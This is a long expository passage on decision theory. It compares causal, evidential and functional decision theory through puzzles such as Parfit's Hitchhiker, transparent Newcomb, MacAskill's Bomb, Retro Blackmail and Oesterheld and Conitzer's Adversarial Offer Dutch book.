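The philosopher Derek Parfit thought that Gauthier's test is too demanding even for an agent who has gained from her policy. In *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* (2001), he imagines a man and a woman on a desert island who can read each other's intentions. The man always carries out his threats and hopes to enslave the woman by threatening to explode a bomb. She makes herself into someone who ignores all threats, because that is her only way to stay free. Then, in a momentary lapse, he threatens to blow them both up unless she gives him a coconut.

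Gauthier once accepted that she should ignore the threat and die. He later held that she should act on her disposition only if she still has reason to believe that acquiring it made her life go better. Parfit replies with a version in which the disposition saved her life some time ago, so she meets this condition. A rescue party has just landed on the beach, and she will soon be free if she hands over the coconut. Parfit finds it absurd that she should die now because of a benefit she has already received.

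Parfit allows that it was rational for her to become someone who ignores threats, since he thinks the ordinary theory of self-interest recommends acquiring such a disposition whenever this can be expected to make one's life go better. But he denies that acting on the disposition must then be rational. Schwarz makes the same distinction between the engineer's choice and the choice of the agent she builds. Levy, in *On the Rationalist Solution to Gregory Kavka's Toxin Puzzle*, likewise argues that drinking the toxin need not be rational just because intending to drink it is.

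A blackmailer who can see that his victim will refuse doesn't care who is right about this. But which side she believes may affect whether she can bring herself to refuse. If Kavka is right that people can't rationally intend what they see no reason to do, someone who agrees with Parfit may need drugs or hypnosis to form the intention to refuse, while a follower of Gauthier could simply decide to. Parfit grants that believing Gauthier's theory might be useful for this reason, but answers that usefulness is a practical reason to acquire the belief, not evidence that it is true.

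An agent loses nothing by making a resolution, and loses something only when she has to act on it. Resolutions work only for people who can keep them after they have stopped being useful, and only if others can recognise such people.

### Wanting to refuse

An agent with different motives can avoid Kavka's obstacle, because she has a reason to carry out the costly act. The economist Robert Frank argued in *Passions Within Reason* (1988) that emotions can work as commitments. Someone who gets angry when cheated will retaliate even at a loss to herself, and people who can recognize this from signs that are hard to fake have reason not to cheat her.

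Schwarz makes a similar point against FDT. In his example, Stormy considers blackmailing Donald over an indiscretion, and a refusal would hurt them both. If Donald is so proud that he would rather they both suffer than pay her, CDT tells him to refuse. If Stormy knows this, she has no reason to blackmail him. Schwarz concludes that CDT agents with a vengeful streak rarely face blackmail either, so avoiding it doesn't require a new theory of rational choice. If he wanted to build an agent that would do well in a world like ours, he would build one that follows CDT and cares about other people.

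Pride has to deter giving in as strongly as a contract's penalty would. The stock-trading agent would have to dislike giving in as much as losing $50 million, and the woman with the $1 letter would have to dislike it about as much as losing her career. Motives this strong are hard to confine to blackmail. A person who would give up her career over a dollar is likely to have other damaging quarrels, often with people who never tried to predict her. If a blackmailer misjudges her, she also loses as much money as anyone else who refuses, though she may feel that it was worth it.

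Changing one's motives on purpose also seems strange to the person making the change. Kavka's good person has to become someone she would despise. Parfit discusses an example from Schelling in which a robber threatens to kill a man's children unless he opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him very irrational for a while, and the robber sees that threatening him is now pointless. Parfit thinks taking the drug is rational. But while the drug lasts, the man burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them and beats his children because he loves them.

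Changed motives don't help with every predictor either. Schwarz's caring agent would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Schwarz doesn't mind this, because he thinks such situations practically never arise in worlds like ours.

### Retro Blackmail

Contracts, resolutions and new motives protect an agent only if they affect what the blackmailer expects. Soares and Fallenstein designed Retro Blackmail so that nothing the agent does can affect those expectations. The virus and the sums are the same as in Counterfactual Blackmail, but the researcher has a copy of the agent's original source code. After he obtains the copy, and before he decides whether to release the virus, the agent gets a chance to rewrite itself so that it will refuse to pay. The agent knows the whole situation. The researcher knows the agent will have this chance, and uses the original code to work out whether the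 agent will take it.

If the old code shows that the agent would rewrite itself and refuse, the researcher leaves it alone and the agent loses nothing. The agent therefore appears to have strong reason to rewrite itself. But an agent that follows causal decision theory (CDT) treats the researcher's forecast as something it can no longer influence.

| | Forecast: it will rewrite itself, so no virus | Forecast: it will not, so the virus is released |
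|---|---|---|
| Agent rewrites itself | Loses nothing | Refuses and loses $150 million |
| Agent stays as it is | Loses nothing | Pays and loses $100 million |

Rewriting itself makes no difference in the left-hand column and costs the agent an extra $50 million in the right-hand column, so the agent declines. The researcher follows the same reasoning in the old code, foresees that the agent will decline, and releases the virus.

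If its programmers were about to install the change as a patch, the agent might even pay to stop them. Let *p* be the probability it assigns to the copy avoiding the patch. It then expects the patch to cost it $50 million × *p*, and will pay anything less than that to prevent it. At *p* = 0.5, the limit is $25 million. Soares and Fallenstein note that *p* can consistently be 1, depending on how one draws the agent's diagram of causes and effects, and that the agent would then be willing to pay $49 million. If it paid that and then paid the researcher, it would lose $149 million, whereas an agent that welcomed the patch would lose nothing.

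Whether CDT recommends binding oneself depends on timing. Soares and Fallenstein describe an agent that is about to be copied and will then play a Prisoner's Dilemma against the copy. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, but each does better by defecting, whatever the other does. Before the copying, a CDT agent rewrites itself to cooperate, because the copy will inherit the change. If it misses that chance, it won't make the change afterwards, because the change would then affect only itself. A CDT agent that can rewrite itself can therefore prepare for predictions based on its future code. It can't prepare in this way for a predictor who has its original code, even if it rewrites itself before he obtains that code, because the changes won't appear in his version.

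The agent's reasoning would be correct if the researcher didn't know that the agent could rewrite itself. He would then predict payment and release the virus, and the change would cost the agent $50 million. But he does know, and the copy of the agent he studies faces the same choice and has the same reasons. Soares and Fallenstein want an agent to reason that the copy will reach the same conclusion it does, so if it accepts the change, the researcher will have foreseen this and not released the virus.

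Pride would still protect the agent in Retro Blackmail if the agent's designers had included pride from the start, because the researcher would find it in the original code. An agent that follows CDT and began without pride has no reason to acquire it later to deter him.

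## Choosing a policy instead of an act

The agent in Retro Blackmail would also be safe if its original code had responded to any message by working out which policy would have been best before anything happened, and then following it. The researcher would see this in the code, predict a refusal and leave the agent alone.

This way of deciding is *policy selection*. The agent computes the expected utility of each available policy from the standpoint it had before observing anything, taking into account how the policy affects other people's forecasts. It picks the policy with the highest expected utility, then performs the act that policy assigns to what it has actually observed. With two acts, there are four policies to compare if there are two possible observations, and 1,024 if there are ten.

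An agent that decides this way can still learn from experience, though MacAskill (2019) doubts this in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*. He imagines someone who expected to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus but, after tasting both, prefers hummus. Judged by her earlier expectations, he argues, she should order avocado, which is absurd. Abram Demski, who defends policy selection, replied that ordering whichever sandwich turns out to taste better is also a policy. Even by her earlier expectations, that policy is better than always ordering avocado.

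When nobody predicts the agent's behavior, following the best policy means taking the best act given the evidence, because what she would do after one observation doesn't affect the outcome if she observes something else. The best policy can include an act that isn't the best one given the evidence when somebody responds to what she would do in a situation that may never arise.

### Parfit's Hitchhiker and the transparent boxes

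Parfit's Hitchhiker is a problem from Parfit's book *Reasons and Persons*. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, an agent is dying in the desert when a driver offers to take her to the city if she agrees to withdraw $1,000 from a cash machine there and hand it over. The driver can't enforce the agreement but can detect lies with 99% accuracy. Being left to die would be as bad for the agent as losing $1,000,000.

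Paying is locally costly once the agent is in the city. Under CDT, she should keep the money because she has already had the ride. Under EDT, she should also keep it, because she already knows that she is safe, and paying would only be evidence that she was $1,000 poorer. But an agent who expects to reason this way can't honestly promise to pay, so the driver nearly always leaves her behind.

Policy selection compares paying with keeping the money from the standpoint before the driver judges her. Let *a* be the probability that the driver judges her correctly, whichever policy she has. If her policy is to pay, she gets a ride with probability *a*, at a cost of $1,000, and otherwise loses $1,000,000. If her policy is to keep the money, she loses $1,000,000 with probability *a* and otherwise rides free. Paying is the better policy when

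1,000 × *a* + 1,000,000 × (1 − *a*) < 1,000,000 × *a*,

which holds when *a* is greater than 1,000,000/1,999,000, or about 50.03%. At 99%, an agent who would pay loses $10,990 on average, and one who would keep the money loses $990,000.

A victim whose policy is to refuse blackmail seldom suffers the threatened harm if the blackmailer predicts well. The hitchhiker whose policy is to pay for her rescue does have to pay almost every time, because a driver who expects to be paid rescues her.

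Yudkowsky and Soares credit a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent to Gary Drescher's 2006 book *Good and Real*. The predictor puts $1,000,000 in the second box only if she forecasts that the agent, on seeing both boxes full, will leave the $1,000 behind. If she is right 99% of the time, the four policies have these expected payoffs:

| If the second box is full | If the second box is empty | Expected payoff |
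|---|---|---|
| Take only the second box | Take only the second box | $990,000 |
| Take only the second box | Take both boxes | $990,010 |
| Take both boxes | Take only the second box | $10,010 |
| Take both boxes | Take both boxes | $11,000 |

The best policy is to leave the $1,000 when the million is visible and take the $1,000 when the second box is empty. CDT and EDT recommend taking both boxes in either case.

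Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this problem is equivalent to the hitchhiker's, and the payoffs support this. Under the best policy, the agent gets $1,000,000 from a full second box. If she takes both boxes, she gets $1,001,000 when the second is full and $1,000 when it is empty. Subtracting $1,001,000 from each payoff gives the hitchhiker's results: a loss of $1,000 for paying, nothing for keeping the money, and a loss of $1,000,000 in the desert. The required accuracy is therefore also 50.03%.

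Many people nevertheless think that one should pay the driver but take both transparent boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that this intuition comes from the wording of the two problems, and they put little trust in it. They also mention that a hitchhiker who doesn't pay betrays someone who saved her life, which may be more than a difference in wording. If she cares about not betraying the driver, CDT also gives her a reason to pay, and few people would feel the same about a predictor with two boxes.

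### Two separate ideas

Policy selection combines two ideas. The first is to judge policies as one would before observing anything. Wei Dai proposed this in a 2009 blog post, *Towards a New Decision Theory*, and his approach became known as updateless decision theory (UDT). The second idea, which is central to FDT, is to treat a forecast as depending on one's own decision procedure. Only some problems require both.

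| Problem | Must she let the forecast vary with her choice? | Must she set aside what she has observed? |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a sandwich | No | No |
| Newcomb's problem with an opaque box | Yes | No |
| Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy | Yes | No |
| Parfit's Hitchhiker | Yes | Yes |
| Transparent Newcomb problem | Yes | Yes |
| Counterfactual Blackmail | Yes | Yes |

EDT lets the forecast vary with the choice but still conditions on what the agent has observed. Its followers therefore take one box in Newcomb's problem when its contents are hidden, but refuse to pay the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker once they reach the city.

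Setting the observation aside does not help if the agent still treats the prediction as fixed. Just before she sees the transparent boxes, she would reason that a policy of always taking both could gain her $1,000 and could not lose her anything. She could imagine choosing before the prediction, when her policy could still affect it, but whether this is possible depends on how the predictor works. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) considers a predictor who judges people by their DNA at birth. An agent who reasons causally from any point after her birth would then choose to take both boxes.

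An FDT agent doesn't need such an earlier standpoint. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the agent and the predictor to two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe. Both give 7,336 for 6,288 + 1,048 because they compute the same function, though neither affects the other. Yudkowsky and Soares call this kind of link *subjunctive dependence*. If both calculators happen to be pink, their colours aren't linked in this way, since one would still be pink if the other were green. They think an accurate forecast subjunctively depends on the agent's decision.

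The difference from CDT appears in the formulas. If *V* is the payoff and *x* is what the agent observes, CDT chooses the act *a* that maximises

E(*V* | do(act = *a*), observation = *x*).

Here "do" means setting the act to *a* and changing only what the act causes. FDT chooses the *a* that maximises

E(*V* | do(output for *x* = *a*)).

An FDT agent evaluates an act by supposing that its decision procedure outputs that act for the input *x*, and everything that depends on the output changes with it, including the predictor's forecast. A CDT agent treats *x* as a fact about the world, whereas an FDT agent uses it to identify which output it is choosing. An FDT agent who sees both boxes full and considers taking both therefore imagines a case in which the predictor foresaw this and left the second box empty. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version of FDT that ranks whole policies, but they believe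 the difference matters only in some problems with several agents.

Setting aside an observation is hardest to accept in *counterfactual mugging*, a puzzle that Vladimir Nesov posted on the discussion site LessWrong in 2009. A predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, he asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, he gives her $10,000, provided he predicts that she would have paid on tails. A policy of paying is worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950 on average, and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. But an agent who has seen tails knows that she will never get the $10,000. Gauthier's revised test is whether keeping a commitment leaves the agent better off than never having made it. By this test, the hitchhiker should pay, because she gives up $1,000 but keeps her life, while the agent who sees tails should not, because she would only lose $100.

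### Arguments for following the best policy

Yudkowsky and Soares defend leaving the $1,000 behind with an argument from precommitment. Followers of CDT and of EDT would both bind themselves to one-boxing if they knew about the transparent problem in advance. Yudkowsky and Soares think a good theory would let them take one box without being bound and would endorse its own use, whereas CDT advises its followers to stop using it for future predictions. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, the causal decision theorists Simon Burgess and James Joyce accept this and hold that a rational agent can be inconsistent over time.

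MacAskill sees nothing wrong with a theory that advises people to decide by something other than the theory itself. A chess player wins by checkmating the opponent's king, but someone who thought only about checkmate would play badly, so good players follow rules such as not bringing the queen out too early. Similarly, CDT could be the right standard for judging acts even if people do better when they decide by some other rule. This answers the charge that CDT undermines itself, but the comparison is imperfect. A chess player follows her rules in the hope of reaching checkmate, whereas an agent who has trained herself to pay the driver will fail to meet CDT's standard whenever the training works.

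Another argument starts from the common view among economists that a fully rational agent should never expect to be worse off for learning something. But an EDT follower would pay for a blindfold before facing the transparent boxes. If the predictor foresees the blindfold, the problem becomes the opaque version, and she expects $990,000 instead of $11,000. She would therefore pay up to $979,000 for the blindfold. An FDT follower would pay nothing, because she takes one box whether or not she looks.

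The argument is stronger against EDT than against CDT, since CDT's followers would take both boxes even if blindfolded. It is also unclear whether the economists' principle applies here, because it fits an agent who decides alone. Kavka noted in his discussion of deterrence that knowing less can help when other people respond to how one will act. An FDT follower avoids being harmed by the information only by acting as if she didn't have it, which is what critics of FDT object to.

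Yudkowsky and Soares argue mainly from results. Followers of CDT and EDT nearly always find the second box empty, because predictors can work out that they take both boxes. They say everyone would be glad to hear that a beloved daughter followed FDT, since she would get more of what she wants. It would be strange if parents had reason to hide the correct theory from their children.

Schwarz replies that it depends on how one measures success. If two people see the same thing in the second box, whether it is full or empty, the one who takes both boxes leaves with $1,000 more. CDT's followers therefore do better in each situation, but FDT's followers do better overall because they tend to find the box full. Answering comments on his post, Schwarz agreed that selfish FDT agents often do better on average across a population. He thinks a more adequate test is which theory gives better results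 over a wide range of decision problems, regardless of how the agent came to face them, but he admits that he can't prove this.

How well a theory's followers do also depends on the world they live in. If FDT's followers were burned at the stake, MacAskill would hope that his daughter followed any other theory. He adds that nobody could carry out the calculations of CDT, EDT or FDT at every moment, so a real person would do best to decide by a collection of rough rules. Yudkowsky and Soares restrict their claim to "fair" problems, in which the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on her behaviour in the problem at hand. This excludes problems that punish people for their theory, but allows those that reward anyone who is predictably going to take one box.

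They acknowledge that they can't yet define fairness precisely. Suppose somebody keeps a copy of an FDT agent and fines anyone who acts as the copy does. This rule mentions only acts, but the original always pays the fine, while other people may escape it. Schwarz adds that causal decision theorists won't accept Newcomb's problem as fair either, because the payoff depends on the contents of a box that the agent can't influence.

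Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, offers a more exact measure. He compares theories by what would happen if a whole population were led to follow each one, for example through education or public policy. Under certain assumptions, the best theory on this measure is one of his own, on which people should maximise a subjective model of their own counterfactual utility, meaning how well they would fare under each act. A formal measure makes it much easier to check whether one theory outperforms another. The choice of measure is still open, though, and Schwarz has already rejected average success across a population as a test of rational choice.

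### The bomb

MacAskill's main counterexample is a case he calls Bomb. An agent must take one of two open boxes, Left or Right. Right is empty and costs $100 to take. Left is free but contains a bomb that will slowly burn her to death if she takes it. A predictor who died long ago simulated the agent to see which box she would take, and put the bomb in Left only if the simulation took Right. The predictor left a note saying that she had forecast Right. Her forecasts are wrong once in a trillion trillion times. The agent is the last person in the universe, and nobody will ever predict her again.

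Under FDT, she should take Left, because if her procedure gave that answer, the predictor would almost certainly have left the box empty. A policy of taking Left gives her a one in a trillion trillion chance of burning to death, while a policy of taking Right costs her $100. On average, then, Left is the better policy unless burning to death is worse for her than losing $100 trillion trillion. MacAskill thinks that she should obviously pay the $100. He appeals to a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, under which an agent who is certain what each of her acts will bring should choose the one that brings her the most.

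One commenter pointed out that MacAskill doesn't say what the simulated agent sees. If the simulated agent sees an empty Left box, the forecast doesn't depend on what the real agent would do on finding a bomb, so the best policy is to take Left when it is empty and Right when Left contains a bomb. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"*, a blog post from July 2026, resolves this by stipulating that the predictor forecasts what the agent would do on seeing a bomb in Left. FDT and common sense then conflict as MacAskill intended.

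Demski accepts FDT's recommendation. He compares an agent who takes Left despite the bomb to a gambler who made an excellent bet at odds of a trillion trillion to one and lost. The loss doesn't show that the bet was a mistake. In his view, a decision problem should include an account of how agents come to face it, and policies should be judged by how well they do over everything that could have happened. But the agent, unlike the gambler, can still avoid the loss by taking Right. She is more like a gambler who has lost and could leave without paying, and the two sides disagree about whether she ought to pay.

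Schwarz's case of the woman who can escape ruin for $1 raises the same issue with less extreme figures, if the blackmailer predicts accurately enough that refusing is the better policy. A reader of his post passed on a reply by the LessWrong user dxu, who argued that the woman might be only a hypothetical version of the victim, whom the blackmailer is considering while he decides whether to write. On dxu's view, if she would refuse to pay, she is almost certainly hypothetical. Schwarz answered that he is sure he is real and that nothing he does could make him hypothetical. He also admitted in his post that neither side can prove its verdict from neutral premises.

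Defenders of FDT have continued to write about Bomb. *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory*, a 2021 blog post, answers MacAskill's objections one by one, starting with Bomb. A 2025 post, *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems*, argued that one-boxing must be the answer to Newcomb's problem if the agent and the predictor both subjunctively depend on the agent's decision procedure. Critics can grant this and ask when such a dependence exists.

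### Supposing that a procedure gives a different answer

Most ways of predicting people don't involve running their decision procedure. MacAskill imagines a predictor who knows only that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both. On the most natural reading, FDT treats this as a mere correlation and recommends taking both boxes, even though one-boxers may end up richer, as they do in the original problem. Demski is willing to accept this implication. MacAskill thinks FDT then loses much of its appeal, because the case for one-boxing never seemed to depend on how the predictor worked.

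He also doubts that there is any fact about whether two physical systems run the same procedure. He imagines a foreign calculator that puts a minus sign in front of every answer where ours has none, and omits it where ours has one. If people there use the sign for negative numbers, as we do, the calculator computes a different function from ours, but if they use it for positive numbers, it computes the same function in a different notation. The physical process is the same in both cases, so which function the calculator computes depends on how people interpret the sign.

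Schwarz raises a problem with supposing that a decision procedure gives a different output. A deterministic procedure can give only one output for a given input, so this is like supposing that a sum has a different answer. Mathematicians do suppose falsehoods, such as that there is a largest prime number, but only to derive a contradiction, and anything follows from a contradiction. By that reasoning, if FDT had recommended taking both boxes, the second box would have been empty and would also have contained a million dollars.

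Schwarz adds that an agent's probabilities become incoherent if it supposes something that the axioms of arithmetic rule out while remaining certain of those axioms. It also isn't clear what else should change under the supposition. If changing FDT's output in one problem also changes its output in others, FDT may recommend an act in one problem because of the benefits of a different act in another.

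Yudkowsky and Soares regard the difficulty as technical. They point out that mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false, even though either the conjecture or its negation is probably contradictory. But those mathematicians don't know which one is contradictory, whereas an FDT agent who has worked out that she takes one box must still be able to ask what would happen if her procedure gave a different output. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that nobody has a satisfactory account of this, and they call discovering such dependences from evidence perhaps the largest open problem for their theory.

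An agent can select a policy without supposing anything impossible. Schwarz wonders why an FDT agent shouldn't suppose that she is the kind of agent who takes one box in this problem. That supposition isn't contradictory, since some possible agents do take one box.

His example Procreation shows that the two suppositions can lead to different choices. A man is deciding whether to have children, knowing that they would make him miserable. He values existing, even miserably, and has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended having no children, his father might well have had none, and the man would never have been born. So FDT recommends that he have children.

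Suppose that he values a childless life at 10, a miserable life with children at 4, and never existing at 0. Suppose he also thinks that if FDT had recommended having no children, he would have had a 30% chance of existing. If he follows FDT, he compares 4 with 0.3 × 10 = 3 and has children. But his own character had no effect on his father, so if he asks only which policy would be best for him to have, he compares 4 with 10 and has none. Schwarz's engineer would also choose the childless policy.

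A commenter objected that if every generation of a family follows FDT and always copies the one before, each father faces the same problem, and nothing in the story explains why the first one had children. If the father only probably made the same choice as his son, the commenter added, FDT does better because it makes the son more likely to exist. Schwarz replied that he had meant the probabilistic version and could see no meaningful sense in which FDT agents do better. A family of FDT followers would contain more people than one whose members preferred to stay childless, but each would be worse off. The larger number counts in FDT's favour only if people who are never born count as having lost something.

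### Causal arguments for taking one box

*When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal 2026) tries to reach the best policy by causal reasoning alone, arguing that CDT gives the right answer in every version of Newcomb's problem. Neal says that predictors that exploit statistical patterns in how people choose could exist today. They would be accurate enough for EDT to recommend one box, but he would take both. He argues that a nearly perfect predictor would have to simulate the participant's thoughts. If consciousness depends on what a system does rather than what it is made of, the simulation would be conscious too, and the participant couldn't tell whether she was the simulation or the original. Taking one box might then cause the predictor to fill it, so CDT recommends one box.

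Cooper and colleagues calculate that if the agent thinks she is equally likely to be the simulation or the real person, one-boxing is better by 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500. They also consider a predictor who is right 75% of the time, against whom a policy of one-boxing is worth $750,000 and a policy of two-boxing $251,000. They model this predictor as tossing a coin, running a simulation if it lands tails, and filling the box at random otherwise. Philosophers disagree about how to assign probabilities in such cases. One method gives the agent a 1/4 chance of being the simulation and another gives 1/3, but CDT recommends one-boxing under both.

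Cooper and colleagues prove that this approach works quite generally when other people's behaviour varies smoothly with the agent's policy. There are then beliefs the agent can have about whether she is the original that make CDT permit the best policy, although it may permit worse ones too. But they also find problems in which other people's behaviour changes abruptly and no reasonable theory of such beliefs always works. Abrupt changes can arise in plausible cases. For example, if a blackmailer writes only when his victim's chance of paying is above 60%, a rise from 59% to 61% makes him write.

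The same reasoning can apply to transparent boxes. If the predictor simulates an agent looking at two full boxes, someone who sees two full boxes may be that simulation, and the money in front of her may not be real. But she has a reason to leave the $1,000 only if, as a simulation, she would care how much the real person gets. One of MacAskill's commenters described an agent in Bomb who doesn't care, and who takes Right because she will vanish whatever she chooses if she is the simulation, and Left will kill her if she is real. The commenter noted that UDT can't represent this kind of selfishness, because it assigns value to whole histories of the world without marking which person in them is the agent.

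### Agreement about the policy

Much of this dispute remains even when everyone agrees on the best policy. MacAskill proposes applying CDT to characters and rules as well as acts. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, it may then be right to be a person who cooperates, because others can tell what sort of person one is, even though the right act is to defect. He says blackmail and Parfit's Hitchhiker are similar. Like Parfit and Schwarz, he judges the character and the act separately.

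Demski thinks these distinctions do not resolve the disagreement. In his view, the best decision procedure follows the best policy, which takes the best acts, so a theory that judges each of them separately contains a mistake. For problems with a single decision maker, he describes policy selection as dropping the requirement that a policy also be the best one from every later point onwards. Backward induction depends on that requirement. It rules out paying in the city, because by then paying is a pure loss, and therefore rules out any honest promise to pay.

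Comparing payoffs can't settle this disagreement, because both sides accept that at 99% accuracy the hitchhiker loses $10,990 on average if her policy is to pay and $990,000 if it is to refuse. With enough warning, someone who agrees with MacAskill could train herself to pay, but she would hand over the $1,000 believing that the act was a mistake, while a follower of FDT would believe that it was right. If the driver found them both in the desert and neither had had time to prepare, the driver would probably take only the follower of FDT.

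## How a predictor can take money from causal and evidential decision theorists

A two-boxer who finds the opaque box empty, or a hitchhiker whom the driver leaves in the desert, misses out on something that predictors give to other people, but neither spends money they could have kept. Oesterheld and Conitzer looked for a case in which a causal decision theorist does spend such money, even though nobody threatens him and he can walk away.

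### Adversarial Offer

In the case called Adversarial Offer, a seller has two closed boxes for sale at $1 each, and the buyer may take one or neither. Yesterday she predicted what he would do and put $3 in each box she expected him not to buy. If she expected him to buy the first box, only the second contains money, and if she expected him to buy nothing, both do. Her predictions are right 75% of the time, and they both know it. The buyer cares only about his average gain, and he has no random device whose result she couldn't foresee.

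If the buyer purchases a box, there is a 75% chance that the predictor foresaw this and left it empty. The box contains 0.25 × $3 = $0.75 on average. Since it costs $1, the buyer loses an average of $0.25 to the predictor. A follower of EDT buys nothing, because choosing a box is evidence that it is empty.

A follower of CDT reasons that he can't affect what she did yesterday, so he values each box by how likely he thought it was to contain money before he took his own choice into account. Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the probabilities he gives to her having expected him to buy the first box and the second box, and *p*₀ the probability that she expected him to buy neither. These three add up to 1. Each box contains money unless she expected him to buy it, so he thinks the first is full with probability *p*₀ + *p*₂ and the second with probability *p*₀ + *p*₁. These two probabilities add up to 1 +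 *p*₀, so at least one of them is ½ or more. Since a full box contains $3, that box is worth at least $1.50 to him, or at least $0.50 after he has paid for it, and he buys it.

| She expected him to buy the first box | The second box | Neither | His value for the first box, less the price | His value for the second box, less the price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0% | $0.50 | $0.50 |
| 80% | 20% | 0% | −$0.40 | $1.40 |
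| 20% | 20% | 60% | $1.40 | $1.40 |

The buyer pays for a box whatever he thinks the seller has predicted. If he is fairly sure that she expects him to take the first box, the second seems worth more than its price, and if he thinks she expects him to refuse, both do.

As soon as the buyer has paid, he knows which box he chose. His choice is evidence about what the predictor predicted, so he now agrees with her that the box is worth only $0.75. He could have foreseen this regret. So could the man in the older puzzle Death in Damascus, who flees to another city knowing that Death has probably predicted where he will go.

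Experience doesn't help the buyer either. After 100 rounds of Adversarial Offer, he would have lost about $25. In the next round, the probabilities he assigns to each box containing money would still add up to at least 1, so one of the boxes would still look worth buying. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) describes a similar game that a causal decision theorist cannot win but keeps playing because he ignores the predictor's model of him.

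With $3 in the boxes, the seller makes a profit only if she is right more than two thirds of the time. She needs less accuracy if she puts in less money. Suppose she is right with probability ½ + ε and puts *X* dollars in each box that she expects the buyer not to buy. He expects at least one of the boxes to contain *X*/2 or more on average, so he buys whenever *X* is above 2. The box he buys actually contains (½ − ε) × *X* on average, so she profits whenever *X* is below 2/(1 − 2ε). If ε is greater than zero, she can always choose an amount between these limits. At 55% accuracy, the limits are $2 and about $2.22. If she chooses $2.10, the buyer expects to gain at least 5 cents, and she makes an average of 5.5 cents per sale. Against someone who always buys a box, she would be right half the time by guessing, so she only has to predict better than chance.

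### Paying to avoid one's own choice

The buyer in Adversarial Offer loses money only on average, since one purchase in four leaves him $2 better off. A causal decision theorist may also object that the dispute is about how to calculate averages. Oesterheld and Conitzer therefore extended the case into a *Dutch book*, a set of bets or deals that someone will accept although together they guarantee a loss. Philosophers often use Dutch books to argue that a person's beliefs or choices are inconsistent.

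Oesterheld and Conitzer build a Dutch book here by giving the buyer an extra choice before the purchase. Letting him return the box afterwards for a small fee might not work, even though he is bound to regret buying it. If he knows about this option in advance, he can see that he will end up with no box and a fee to pay, so he may not buy. In their version, the seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday, she tells the buyer that for $0.20 she will not make the offer.

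On Monday, the buyer thinks about his Tuesday choice as he would anyone else's. He knows that he will buy one of the boxes and that it will probably be empty, so he expects to lose $0.25. Paying $0.20 is cheaper, so he pays. He could have kept all of his money by turning down both offers. The seller would prefer him to keep the $0.20, because she expects to make $0.25 from him on Tuesday.

Someone who followed EDT on Monday but knew he would follow CDT on Tuesday would also pay that Monday.

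Lewis defended two-boxers by arguing that they never had the chance of a million dollars. That defence doesn't work for the buyer, who can avoid losing money whatever the seller predicted. Oesterheld and Conitzer accept that any theory does badly in a problem that simply pays people for following a rival theory. But such problems don't lead anyone to spend money when they could leave with what they brought.

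The seller also makes money from every buyer who follows CDT, so she has a reason to set up the case and look for more buyers. Newcomb's predictor, in contrast, gives money away, and a causal decision theorist can reasonably say that he will never meet one. Even if he does, he can foresee that the opaque box will be empty, so nobody could charge him more than $1,000 to play.

Causal decision theorists can reply that people's choices often change over time for good reasons. A follower of CDT stops favouring one-boxing once Newcomb's predictor has examined her, and a follower of EDT does so once she sees inside the boxes. But nothing like this happens between Monday and Tuesday, since the boxes are already full or empty on Monday and the buyer learns nothing new overnight. The only change is that a future choice has become his present one. Oesterheld and Conitzer add that some of the most influential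 arguments for maximising expected utility are themselves Dutch books, so it would be odd for someone persuaded by those arguments to dismiss this one. They also say that philosophers need a better understanding of what follows from problems with several decisions, but causal decision theorists still have to deal with the single offer.

A version of CDT that chose a policy on Monday and kept to it would avoid the $0.20 payment, because declining both offers is better than opting out. But it would still buy a box if Adversarial Offer came with no earlier decision. This version also makes some choices depend on trivial events. Suppose a woman decides on Thursday whether to eat a peppermint, a predictor scans her brain on Friday, and she faces Newcomb's problem on Saturday. If she follows the policy she would have chosen at her first decision, she takes one box. Without the peppermint decision,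 her first decision would come after the scan, so she would take both boxes.

Oesterheld and Conitzer think another modification is more promising. The buyer could consider several sets of probabilities that all seem reasonable, and judge each option by the set least favourable to it. Each box is probably empty under one of these sets, so he buys neither. He would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, because that is $1,000 better whatever the probabilities are. However, he must give up the usual rule of maximising expected utility with a single set of beliefs.

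### Can the buyer be unpredictable?

The simplest defence of CDT is that nobody could predict its followers well enough to run the scheme. This is hard to maintain because any accuracy above one half is enough, and even rock-paper-scissors programs predict people better than chance. The defence also implies that a deterministic computer program can't follow CDT, which Oesterheld and Conitzer find unsatisfactory.

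Neal gives a more detailed argument that causal reasoning can make a person unpredictable. He discusses the Newcomb insurance problem, devised by the philosopher Arif Ahmed, in which a participant takes one or two boxes and then bets on whether the predictor foresaw her choice. As she leans towards one option, she comes to think that the predictor expected it, which makes the other option look better. Neal imagines giving her a button that switches her choice between the two until a hidden timer runs out. She would keep pressing it, and her final choice would be effectively random, depending on such things as when she thought about dinner. He concludes that a predictor relying on statistical patterns couldn't reach even 80% accuracy, and that only a detailed simulation of her thoughts could.

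A buyer in Adversarial Offer could get into the same state, because leaning towards the first box makes it more likely that the money is in the second. But this happens only if he keeps revising his beliefs as he deliberates, and the buyer Oesterheld and Conitzer describe acts on the beliefs he started with. The seller also needs far less than 80% accuracy. If a program switches back and forth, an exact copy running under the same conditions will switch in the same way.

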